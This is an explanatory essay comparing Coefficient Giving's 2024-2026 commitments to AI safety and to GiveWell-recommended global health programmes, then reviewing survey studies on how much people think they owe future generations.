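Coefficient Giving is an unusually good test case because it funds both AI safety and global health. Its largest funder for both is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The AI figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The other figures are its commitments to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help poor people, such as bednets and vaccinations.

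| Committed by Coefficient Giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| GiveWell's recommendations | About $100 million | About $100 million | $1 billion |

The first two GiveWell figures are the yearly average of a three-year commitment of $300 million and leave out other health grants. Coefficient Giving approved over $400 million in 2025 across its whole programme for people and farm animals, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), so this work still received more than AI safety did that year.

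Until the summer of 2026, funding for AI was pulling ahead of funding for present needs. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), published in December, would have given GiveWell's programmes less than a fifth of what AI safety is now expected to receive. Coefficient Giving raised the sum to $1 billion in July 2026. The next month it announced its largest grant ever, $276 million provided jointly with GiveWell for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

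So in 2026 the AI budget did not grow by shrinking the health budget, and expectations about AI even contributed a little to the increase in the health budget. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the main reason for that increase is that the organisation expects much more money from Good Ventures and other donors in future. A secondary reason is that AI may soon transform the economy. If that goes well, the world could become so much richer that fewer people need aid, so it makes sense to spend the health money while more people still need it.

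However, Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge and says that the future money it is counting on may never arrive. If AI falls short of expectations and the new donors don't appear, spending more in 2026 will leave less to help people who catch malaria in 2035.

In 2023 Coefficient Giving raised the standard that a health grant had to meet. It attributes this to falling assets, better opportunities and "shifting allocations" within its portfolio. The shift could mean that some money moved from health to AI, but the organisation does not say which causes gained.

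Even when both budgets grow, money spent on AI safety can't also be spent on health. Under Coefficient Giving's new standard, a health grant should save a year of healthy life for every $100. At that rate, the $1 billion for AI safety could buy ten million years of healthy life, if charities could find enough projects that meet the standard. They could probably find some, since GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that needs far exceed the money it expects to raise. More than four million young children die each year in poorer countries, most of them from preventable causes.

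Coefficient Giving, however, thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. If it does, much of that spending would protect people alive today, so it would be wrong to count all of it as money diverted to the far future.

One funder's giving does not show what all donors are doing. GiveWell expected to raise $421 million from other sources in 2024 but raised $307 million. There is no evidence that the shortfall came from donors switching to AI, though some may have. Governments, however, have cut funding for global health. GiveWell says about $50 million of its grants in the first half of 2026 went directly to urgent needs created by cuts in foreign aid.

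### What people think they owe later generations

Surveys give very different impressions of whether the public would accept taking something from present needs for the sake of the far future, depending on whether they mention what would be given up.

Martinez and Winter (2022), in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?*, report surveys of over 500 legal academics and over 1,000 American adults. Respondents in both surveys rated, from 0 to 100, how much the law protects various groups and how much it should. They wanted the law to protect people in the far future roughly two and a half to three times as much as they thought it does now, which is about as much as they thought it already protects living people. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers. About three-quarters of the academics thought the law can predictably influence the world more than 100 years ahead, but only 41% said this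 about 1,000 years.

Respondents in these surveys could ask for more protection for future people, present people and animals all at once, without having to give anything up. Similarly, about a third of constitutions in force mention future generations, mostly in connection with the environment or natural resources, but mentioning them does not determine who pays to protect them.

When researchers do mention a sacrifice by present generations, the results are mixed. *Responsibility to future generations* found in surveys from 34 countries that people care about later generations even if this means giving up benefits for present ones. The concern was slightly weaker among poorer people, who have more urgent problems. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) gave 5,095 Americans a more direct choice between saving fewer lives now and possibly saving more in a later generation. People increasingly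 chose to save lives now as the later rescue became less certain and the generation more distant.

Even a strict longtermist would share part of that preference, because saving one person for certain saves more lives on average than a one-in-twenty chance of saving ten. The longtermist objects only to the extra discount for distance in time, which seems to be common. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* reports 15 studies in which participants showed less moral concern for future generations than for the present-day groups they cared about least. Even participants who usually care a great deal about the future did so.

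Stefan Schubert and colleagues studied how distance in time affects loyalty to one's own country, as Schubert summarises in a forum discussion, Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025). They asked Americans to choose between a charity that helps Americans and one that helps whoever needs it most anywhere in the world. The further in the future the recipients lived, the more often people chose the global charity. The effect was slightly smaller when participants were told to assume that the United States would still exist in 500 years. A further study found that people who favour their compatriots over foreigners also tend to favour the living over future people. If so, voters who don't want to pay for AI safety to help people in the year 3000 may not want to pay for bednets in the Congo either, and cutting one budget would not necessarily help the other.

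Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. In two American samples totaling 1,000 people, *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026) found that people underestimate how many future generations their fellow citizens think the government should consider. But citizens prefer policies that bring benefits sooner, which *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2026) describes as a problem for legislators who want to plan far ahead.

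These opinions cannot show how much future people's lives are worth. Majorities have been badly wrong about whose interests count, and surveys leave out some of the people affected, including future people and, when only Americans are surveyed, the Congolese parents whose children need the nets.

Opinions matter more for legitimacy, because a government, unlike a private donor, has to justify its priorities to the people it taxes and regulates. Martinez and Winter call their results a "democratic mandate". But a mandate for a ten-year pause in AI development, for example, would require asking voters about the pause itself and what they might lose from it.
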